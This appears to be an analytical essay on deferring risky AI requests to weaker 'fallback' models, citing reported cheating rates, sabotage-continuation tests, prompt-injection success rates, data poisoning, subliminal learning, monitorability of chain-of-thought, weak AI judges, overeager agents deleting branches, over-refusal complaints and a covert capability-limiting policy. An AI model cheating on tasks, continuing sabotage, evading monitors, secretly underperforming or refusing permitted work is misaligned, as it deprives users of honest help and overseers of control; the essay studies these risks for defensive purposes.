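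Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Switching from Neon to Flash would lower the total harm only if Flash did less than about an eighth as much damage each time it cheated. That is unlikely for harms like deleting a colleague's file, which either model can do easily. But Flash is both from an older generation and from Google's faster, cheaper line, so this comparison can't show which difference explains its higher rate of cheating.

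Other results in the tracker suggest that capability is not the main cause. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and the less capable Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, though Fable's flagged requests go to older Opus models, not to Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer seems to matter a lot.

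A strong model can also do more damage each time it cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because stronger models may find methods that are harder to detect. AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds, since its automated monitor may miss some cases. A company that compares two models only by their detected cheating rates may therefore underestimate the risk from the stronger one.

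Anthropic's broader tests of misbehaviour give mixed evidence on whether more capable models behave better. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, meaning that its behaviour matches its developers' intentions less closely. But Opus 5, released less than a month later, scored better than the more capable Mythos 5 on most measures in an audit of about 3,200 sessions for each model.

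UK AISI found a much larger difference. It gave models a record of an AI agent that had begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often they actively continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so in 13.6% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 0.8% and Opus 5 in 0.1%. On this measure, both of Fable's fallbacks are much safer than the model they replace. AISI cautions that all of these models could tell its tests from real use when asked, so they might behave differently outside the tests.

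### Deleted files and wrong answers

A weaker model seems most obviously worse when the harm is accidental, and test results for OpenAI's coding agents partly support this. OpenAI tests whether an agent preserves the user's changes and avoids accidentally destroying data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.86 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

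The models ranked differently on long tasks. OpenAI tested whether agents could undo their own changes after a long session without damaging the user's work. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.18 for preserving that work, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.08 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.53. GPT-5.3-Codex, the newer of the two Codex models, was therefore better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding accidents on the main test but worse on this one. Neither result directly measures OpenAI's fallback, because GPT-5.3-Codex handed risky requests to GPT-5.2, not to GPT-5.2-Codex.

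Weaker models can also avoid some mistakes by attempting less. Anthropic gave its models confusing evidence about a failing computing job and tested whether they would wrongly take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 4.7, the weaker model, did better than Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7 being more hesitant to act, not to more thorough investigation. The correct response in every case was to do nothing, so hesitation improved a model's results. A hesitant model might do badly when something did need fixing.

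Factual questions involve a similar trade-off. On a test that forbids looking anything up, Opus 5 gave 11% more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also 6% more wrong ones, because it abstained less often. If both figures are shares of all the questions, Opus 4.8 is the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times the benefit of a right one. A doctor checking a drug dose might well prefer the model that abstains more often.

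OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.4 performed similarly overall in health conversations, scoring 63.3% and 62.6% on its main test. GPT-5.4 was more precise when it already had enough information but asked for missing information much less often.

### Size, age and training

A fallback model may be smaller or older than the strong model, or trained differently, and it is hard to tell which of these explains a difference in behaviour.

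The three GPT-5.6 models are the best evidence here about size because they belong to one generation, and prompt injection was more likely to succeed with each step down in capability, but OpenAI may also have trained them differently. Sonnet 5 is a clear counterexample to any general rule that less capable models are easier to redirect.

Newer models are not consistently better at resisting hidden instructions. Opus 5 resists them far better than Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on its predecessor, with an attack success rate of 20.0% compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own tests of known attacks, resistance improved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 when the instructions came through connected services such as email, but fell slightly when they came through other software tools. Those tests drew on the same data as the models' training, so they don't measure how the models would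 handle a new attack.

Training can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its ability. In the influence-campaign test, the clearest example, the versions with less training to refuse harmful requests ran the campaigns, while the normal versions refused. It is harder to trace a particular improvement to a particular kind of training. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded them for leaving those edits alone. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.01 higher than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.12 higher.

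The effect of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, is even harder to isolate. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both list synthetic data from other models as training material but don't identify those models. A smaller model might learn good or bad behavior this way, which affects how far a company can trust it.

A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, attacks on it in coding succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 17% when it didn't. In the browser, reasoning raised the success rate of attacks from 18% to 32%. A company should therefore test its fallback with the settings it will use.

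For cybersecurity requests, the best fallback would combine low skill at attacks with recent safety training. An older model like Opus 4.8 has the low skill but not the recent training. Sonnet 5 looks like a safer choice on several of Anthropic's tests. It built no complete exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8. It also refused slightly more malicious coding requests, and hidden instructions in coding tasks succeeded against it less than a twentieth as often as against Opus 4.8. The two models did about equally well on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

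However, Sonnet 5 would be a less useful fallback, because it successfully handled only 91.6% of permitted cybersecurity requests, compared with 99.8% for Opus 4.8. The additional failures would mainly affect the security workers who already complain about Fable's false positives.

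## Whether the weaker model deserves trust

A company that calls its fallback model trusted is predicting how the model will behave on requests nobody has tried, while test scores describe how it behaved on chosen tasks. The company can base its prediction on evidence that the model can't do the harm, has a good record, or has faults independent of the strong model's. Each of these needs its own test. For example, an old model may be very bad at writing exploits but still make most of the same mistakes as the strong model it replaces.

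### Reasoning that leaves no trace

The inability argument is usually about a dangerous task, such as building a weapon. But a weaker model may also lack the more general ability to work out a complicated plan without writing it down. Today's models solve hard problems by first writing out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, which a person or another model can read. A model that needs written steps to plan a long act of sabotage will leave evidence of the plan, even if it has the skill to carry it out.

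How much a model can do without those steps depends heavily on pretraining, the phase in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers measure success at this with log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but still expects monitoring to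 get harder as models become more intelligent.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. This favours the weaker model if it has to write out more of its reasoning to solve the same problem.

The advantage only covers harms that need a plan. It also requires that somebody read the chain of thought and that the chain of thought reflect what the model is doing. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning showed, and that more training after pretraining reduced this control. But its November study found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase this control. A fallback with weak pretraining could therefore lose some of its advantage in later training.

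### How long a fallback stays weak

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's unwritten reasoning by how long a person would need for the questions that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. This time was roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled about every year since 2019.

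GPT-6 Astra, released the same year as GPT-5.5, broke that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, or two to four doublings. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every test. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on the model, which found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar decline in its tests of new models.

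Pretraining progress sped up at about the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

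If the curve is right, OpenAI's first cybersecurity fallback, GPT-5.2, was well placed by luck, because it was the last model before the improvement. OpenAI's newer fallback, GPT-5.6 Luna, came after the improvement.

The same thing will happen to any company that uses last year's best model as this year's fallback. Suppose an ability doubles every D years and the fallback is L years behind the strong model. Then

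fallback's ability = strong model's ability × 2^(−L/D).

The fallback's absolute ability doubles every D years, as the strong model's does, so it crosses any fixed threshold of danger L years after the strong model. It still always looks reassuringly weak by comparison, because the ratio between the two models' abilities never changes. If OpenAI made Astra a fallback, it could do 15 to 40 minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning, compared with about three minutes' worth for GPT-5.5.

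If a company kept the same fallback indefinitely, harmless users would get a model that falls further behind each year and lacks newer safety training, as Opus 4.8 already does. Most companies will probably replace the fallback, and each replacement will need new tests of inability because the previous model's results don't carry over.

### What a good record is worth

An older model does have one clear advantage, which is that people have used it for longer. The value of that experience depends on how many chances the model had to fail. If it caused no harm in n independent trials, the true failure rate r is, with 95% confidence, below

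r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such trials. If monitoring catches only a share q of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures is roughly 3/(qn), so a company that notices half of all failures needs twice as many trials.

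The trials also have to resemble the requests the fallback will receive. A model may have answered millions of questions about recipes and spreadsheets, but the trigger sends it requests about virology and exploit code. A former flagship like Opus 4.8 has a more relevant record than a small model built to be a fallback, because the public had already asked it many security questions.

Even a very long record can miss a fault that appears only under a rare condition. Someone can create such a fault on purpose by adding documents to a model's training text, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They tested whether a larger model, which learns from far more clean text, needs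 more poisoned documents to be affected.

Souly and colleagues found that larger models did not take more documents to poison. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared in their input, then produced gibberish. In the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share, also determined the effect when the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect in the case they checked.

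These models were small by current standards, and gibberish is a harmless stand-in for more harmful output. But the result still undermines the 3/n calculation, which assumes that failures occur at random. A poisoned model could pass 30,000 trials, or 30 million, if nobody used the phrase. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss this kind of fault. To rule it out, a company needs evidence about where the training text came from as well as how the model behaved.

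A weaker model trained on less text is slightly harder to poison, because an attacker has fewer places to plant the same 250 documents. But two models from one company often learn from overlapping text. If both collections contain the poisoned documents, the fallback may have the fault the company hoped to avoid.

### Faults in common

Independence hardly matters when a classifier diverts a request before the strong model has answered, because then only the weaker model's failures count. It matters a great deal when the system hands over a task because the strong model has gone wrong, or uses the weaker model to check the strong one's work. The chance that both fail is

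P(both fail) = P(strong fails) × P(weaker fails, given that the strong one failed).

In the earlier invented example, the strong model complied with 5% of malicious requests and the weaker one with 8%. If those failures were independent, the two models would both comply with the same malicious request 0.4% of the time. If the weaker model complied with half of the requests that the strong one complied with, that figure would be 2.5%, about six times as high. Each model's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so a company that tests its models separately can't tell which case applies.

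Two models can share a fault through distillation, since a student model will pick up errors that appear in its teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up traits the text doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

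Cloud and colleagues found that this generally requires the teacher and the student to share a base, meaning that both began as copies of the same pretrained model. A short calculation explains why, for a trait that the teacher got from training. Suppose that training changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how small changes to the parameters alter the model's output on number sequences. The teacher's numbers then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

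Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Because a square can't be negative, learning the numbers either moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, and so towards the trait, or leaves it where it was. If the student and teacher have different base models, the same change in parameters affects each differently, and the calculation no longer applies.

This is fairly good news for a fallback much smaller than the strong model, since models of different sizes normally can't share a base. The worry is greater for two versions of one model, whichever of them taught the other. If a new strong model learned from text written by the old one, the old one is no longer an independent backup.

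The effect may be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of adjusting a model that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk is lower for models that developers retrain in full. The strongest early results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but they can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works.

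### How often models make the same mistake

Goel and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025) both found that models make correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites both as finding that the correlation rises as models become more capable.

In a Colombian law benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right only 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

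Choosing a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more room to reason, and passing doubtful cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Using each company's more expensive model didn't remove the correlation between the judges' errors. Some of the grades counted as shared errors may have been correct, though, because the human graders also disagreed with each other.

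If models' errors become more correlated as capability rises, a strong model's errors may be less correlated with a weaker model's than with another strong model's. But the weaker model also makes more mistakes. To find out whether it is a useful check, a company needs to collect cases where the strong model failed and measure how often the weaker model fails on them too.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* offers a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answer. It pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so exactly one of the two is true and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This gives a minimum for the rate of shared error without expert labels, but it can't detect the worse case, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers didn't solve the problem,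 because errors in those readings were at least as correlated and harder to detect.

### The weaker model as judge

Many systems use a weaker model to check a stronger one, because checking every action with the best model would be slow and expensive. Lacking skill at a dangerous task makes a model safer as a fallback, since it can't write an exploit, for example, but less safe as a judge, since it may approve an exploit it doesn't understand.

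How serious this is depends on the harm. Almost any model can recognise a command that deletes a database, but spotting a subtle flaw that a better programmer has hidden in a long program may take nearly as much skill as hiding it.

In auto mode, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code replaces most requests for the user's permission with a judge, a classifier that approves or blocks each potentially risky action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, and worked in two stages. A quick filter blocked anything that looked suspicious, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsidered what the filter had blocked.

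| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting project branches the user wanted to keep. Anthropic had only 52 real examples, so the true miss rate is plausibly between about 9% and 30%.

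In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A judge with more technical skill might have made the same mistake. Anthropic also didn't specify which models took the 52 actions, so the figures don't measure the effect of a known capability gap.

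Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the judge with artificial attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% by August 2026, after Anthropic made changes. The main change was to give the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Some of the judge's apparent weakness can therefore be a lack of context, which is easier to fix than the model itself.

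In the same post, Anthropic compared the judge with people. It had 1,053 paid testers decide whether to approve an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. The judge stopped that command 89% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain such a large difference. An imperfect judge can still be much better than a person who has already approved many commands that day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

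A judge's error rate also applies only to the kind of cases it was measured on. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode let through 81% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The account is second-hand and the scenarios were artificial, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary use, but it is a reason not to apply the 17% to work unlike Anthropic's own.

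To isolate the effect of the gap between the models, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. It rates both with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9% against the better player. The paper studies a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Across a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% in a game called Wargames, 10.0% at finding flaws planted in code, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate. The chances fell further when the models being overseen were stronger.

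These are simple games, and the results come partly from a theoretical model fitted to them. The range matters more than any one number because it shows that the same gap can severely weaken one kind of check and be tolerable for another. The chain is also uncomfortably similar to using each strong model as the next fallback. Suppose a company trusts each new model because the previous trusted model approved it. If the approvals err independently, the chance that all of them were correct is the product of their separate chances. For five approvals that are each 90% reliable, that is 59%.

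### What an operator has to show

An operator should name the harm before calling a model trusted, because the evidence needed depends on the harm. For building exploits or pathogens, the operator has to make the full inability argument, including the margin of safety. Opus 4.8 doesn't pass for exploits, since it sometimes built working ones in Anthropic's tests. Its answers are less dangerous than Fable's, which can be a good reason to use it, but that isn't enough to call it trusted.

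When a harm takes no skill to cause, the operator can't trust the weaker model on the ground that it is incapable of it, and needs a record of safe behavior instead. If the operator accepts a failure rate of at most 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean trials, meaning trials with no detected failures, on the kind of request that its trigger actually diverts to the model. If its monitoring misses 17% of failures, it needs about 3,600. The operator should also be able to account for where the model's training text came from, because no number of clean trials can rule out a planted fault.

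If the weaker model is there to catch or replace a strong model that has gone wrong, the operator should test it on the strong model's real failures and report how many it repeats. The operator should also disclose whether the two models share a base model, training text or a teacher. If the weaker model serves as a judge, the operator should run the same test on the hardest cases the strong model can produce, giving the judge the information it will have in use. The operator has to repeat that test whenever it upgrades the strong model, even if the judge hasn't changed.

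## Who controls the switch

An operator can test its fallback model thoroughly and still misjudge who will use it. The operator writes the rules for switching, but the user, the people who write the text a model reads, and the model can all affect which model answers, for different reasons.

### A test for each party

Take someone who wants to cause harm, and suppose they can do S units of it per request through the strong model and W through the weaker one. These are the same averages as before, but for that person's requests only. If the system defers a share q of their requests, the average harm is

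(1 − q)S + qW,

which is lower than S by q(S − W).

Suppose the person can influence q. If W is below S, they will try to stay on the strong model. At worst, they reduce q to zero and the harm is S, the same as with no fallback. If W is above S, they will try to trigger the deferral, and the harm can rise to W. Deferral therefore protects against a person only if they can do less harm through the weaker model than through the strong one, and only to the extent that they fail to avoid triggering it.

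The same switch can pass this test for one party and fail it for another. For example, the weaker model may be worse at writing exploits but easier to redirect with hidden instructions.

### The operator

The company that runs the system decides what triggers the fallback, which model then answers and what the user sees. A fallback can let the company release a strong model sooner, as Anthropic did with Fable, and can also save it money. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* assumes that platforms will push people to the cheapest option whenever they can.

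How much the operator saves from a fallback depends on how it bills customers. Anthropic charges Opus's rates for answers from Opus, which were half of Fable 5's when Fable 5 launched, so a fallback lowers the customer's bill as well as the company's costs. An operator that charges a flat monthly fee can keep the saving.

Deferral makes a system less safe against a dishonest operator, because adding a second model lets the operator pass off the weaker model's answer as the strong model's. No trigger for deferral can prevent this, since the operator sets the trigger, so users have to rely on labels and on records they can check.

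Developers who build on Anthropic's models share the operator's role. They can accept the fallback that Anthropic recommends for each kind of danger, or choose up to three models from a permitted list. Anthropic starts a fallback only when a safety classifier declines a request. If the strong model is overloaded or fails, the developer gets an error. An outsider therefore can't force a fallback by making the strong model fail, which is how attackers forced browsers back to old encryption. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands. The response sent to the developer includes the name of the model that answered, and the developer decides whether to tell the people using the product.

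A government can overrule the operator. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July.

The order followed the Amazon report on a gap in Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could do everything in that report, so W was about equal to S for that harm and the suspension can't have reduced it much. The government may have worried about what else the gap would expose, and a test on the reported vulnerabilities can't show that.

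### Fable's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, many of its customers objected to how it used its control over the switch. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Opus 4.8. The 319-page system card described other safeguards that users would not see. These covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that pretrain them or designing AI chips.

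Fable would answer these requests itself, with its abilities reduced, instead of handing them to another model. The original wording, which Interconnects quoted, gave examples of how to reduce them, such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or retraining a small number of its parameters. This was not strictly a deferral, but the user would still get a weaker answer than Fable could have given, under Fable's name.

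Anthropic worried that Fable might speed up other developers, whose models could pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of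 power.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes training a ranking model for a small travel website that Ready runs, the sort of work that only AI labs used to do. If Claude gives bad advice on such a project, the developer can't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden limit applied.

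The 0.03% estimate does little to answer this. Suppose Fable gives a bad answer to 5% of ordinary requests and to every request it limits. Across all traffic, hidden limits would then explain about 0.6% of bad answers. But suppose they catch a fifth of the requests from someone who builds training software. For that person, they would explain

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%

of bad answers. These rates are invented, but they show how a limit can be negligible on average and still give the people nearest the boundary good reason to doubt what they read.

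Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. It told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation, in which Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it quickly with very few false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

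*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, considers the restriction legitimate even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive. It calls the secrecy a serious mistake, which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully address the broken trust. Lambert's view seems right, because users still cannot independently check whether a model has other hidden limits.

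### A would-be hacker

Deferral passes the test easily for a user who wants a working exploit. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built one in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If both models comply and the trigger catches 90% of this user's requests, the user succeeds

0.1 × 88.4% + 0.9 × 8.8% = 16.8%

of the time. Just over half of those successes come from the tenth of requests that the trigger misses. This user gains by avoiding the fallback and has no reason to cause one.

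Fable's settings let users edit a flagged message, move the conversation back to Fable or turn automatic switching off, but none of these makes Fable answer a request that the classifier has blocked. If a user switches back, the checks run again, and Anthropic warns that they may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. The settings therefore give honest users some control without giving a hacker the strong model's help.

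A hacker can still try to disguise the request, and Anthropic expects determined attempts. It reports that outside testers found no universal technique in over 1,000 hours of testing, although UK AISI made some progress towards one.

Both companies also consider who is asking. Anthropic is adding account trust signals to its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI describes account-level checks for GPT-5.6 that can carry over between ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and that last longer if the account sends further risky-looking requests. These checks slow repeated attempts at misuse, but a security worker's legitimate requests in Codex can also delay the same person's unrelated questions in ChatGPT.

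When a request is delayed, OpenAI offers to retry it with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, and says it never switches models without telling the user. A hacker can also accept this offer, so it is safe only if Luna is bad enough at attacks to make up for the missing check.

### A user in distress

The test needs a small change for someone in distress, who isn't trying to harm others but may be harmed by a bad answer. S and W then measure the harm that each model's answers do to that person. In September 2025 OpenAI judged that its reasoning models handled these cases better, so it moved people in distress to them.

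Deciding who should be able to stop the switch is much harder. Someone who depends heavily on one model's manner may be at greater risk than most users and also more determined to keep that model. The safeguard may miss such people if everyone can opt out, but a switch that nobody can refuse overrides the choices of many adults who are in no danger.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, some users suspected it of deliberately misleading them about which model they were getting. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI responded by bringing back the older GPT-4o for pro users, fixing faults in the router and raising usage limits. A month later, some of the people who had chosen GPT-4o found that ChatGPT was switching them to another model, and OpenAI gave users no way to opt out.

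According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous user lex-au, technical data revealed on 27 September that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. On 2 September, OpenAI had announced routing for cases of acute distress. Two weeks after that announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "treat our adult users like adults".

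Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). But he described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted was broader than the acute distress in the original announcement. TechRadar reported that it wasn't particularly clear when a switch happened. One user complained of "secret safety routers" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".

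People who raise a sensitive topic are much less likely to be in danger than people who show acute distress, so the wider trigger was justified only if it caused very little trouble for users who were not in danger. Some users reported substantial problems. The Decoder describes neurodivergent users and people under stress who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, and who now encountered more blocked content, overcautious reactions to neutral statements and more frequent loss of context. These complaints are not measurements, and they don't separate the effects of routing from those of changes in the models themselves. But OpenAI still needs to take them seriously, because some of these people may be close to the group it wanted to protect.

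OpenAI had little to gain from leaving the switches unlabelled, because people in distress, unlike hackers, seldom have a reason to study what triggers a switch. A notice might harm someone in crisis who took it as a rejection, but careful wording could reduce that risk.

### Text the user never typed

A web page's author has no account or settings, but can still affect which model answers. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, so a page can cause a fallback even if its author doesn't intend it. For instance, a harmless user might ask Fable to summarise an article about malware, and the article might set off the check. Stored memory and content from connected services can also cause a fallback.

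An attacker who hides instructions in a page gains from a fallback only if the weaker model is easier to redirect. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks were about 16 times as likely to work on Opus 4.8, the cybersecurity fallback, as on Mythos 5, so an attacker could gain from triggering that fallback. Opus 5, the biology fallback, is about as hard to redirect as Mythos 5. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 nearly disappears in a browser, so an attacker has most to gain when an agent is writing code without extra protections. These results come from tests of each model separately and don't show that anyone has triggered a fallback for this purpose.

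Third-party text can also stop an agent's work. If a developer hasn't set up a fallback, a flagged document produces a refusal. Anthropic returns the refusal as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only for errors won't notice it. If the document sets off the biology check, the developer may also pay for the refused request.

Tool descriptions and other reusable instructions can have a similar effect. If they include an instruction for the model to write out its private reasoning, Anthropic may block the request, and there is no recommended fallback for blocked requests in this category. One badly worded description in a popular tool could therefore cause refusals for many developers who use it.

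A company could reduce these problems by removing the suspicious text and keeping the strong model. If a web page set off the check, the system could discard the page and continue without it, or ask the user what to do. A hacker who put a request in a file to set off the check would gain nothing, because the strong model would never act on the file. This approach would hurt users who needed the contents, such as a programmer whose harmless code the classifier flags as malware.

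### How long a switch lasts

In Claude's apps, a conversation that falls back to Opus stays there unless the user changes it. For developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably block again. OpenAI's 2025 router chose a model separately for each message.

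A lasting switch makes false positives much more expensive. Suppose the trigger wrongly flags each turn with probability f, and the user never switches back. In a conversation of n turns, the fallback answers an average share of

1 − (1/n) × [(1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)ⁿ].

If f is 1% and the conversation has 50 turns, the fallback answers 22% of them. If each switch lasted for only one message, it would answer 1%.

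In Anthropic's own tests of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fallbacks in about a fifth of attempts therefore seem to have removed around 70% of the strong model's lead over Opus 4.8, although chance could account for some of a difference this small.

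A lasting switch also increases the danger from hidden instructions, because the weaker model reads everything that follows. At the success rates in Anthropic's coding test, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 52% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 4% of the time against Mythos 5.

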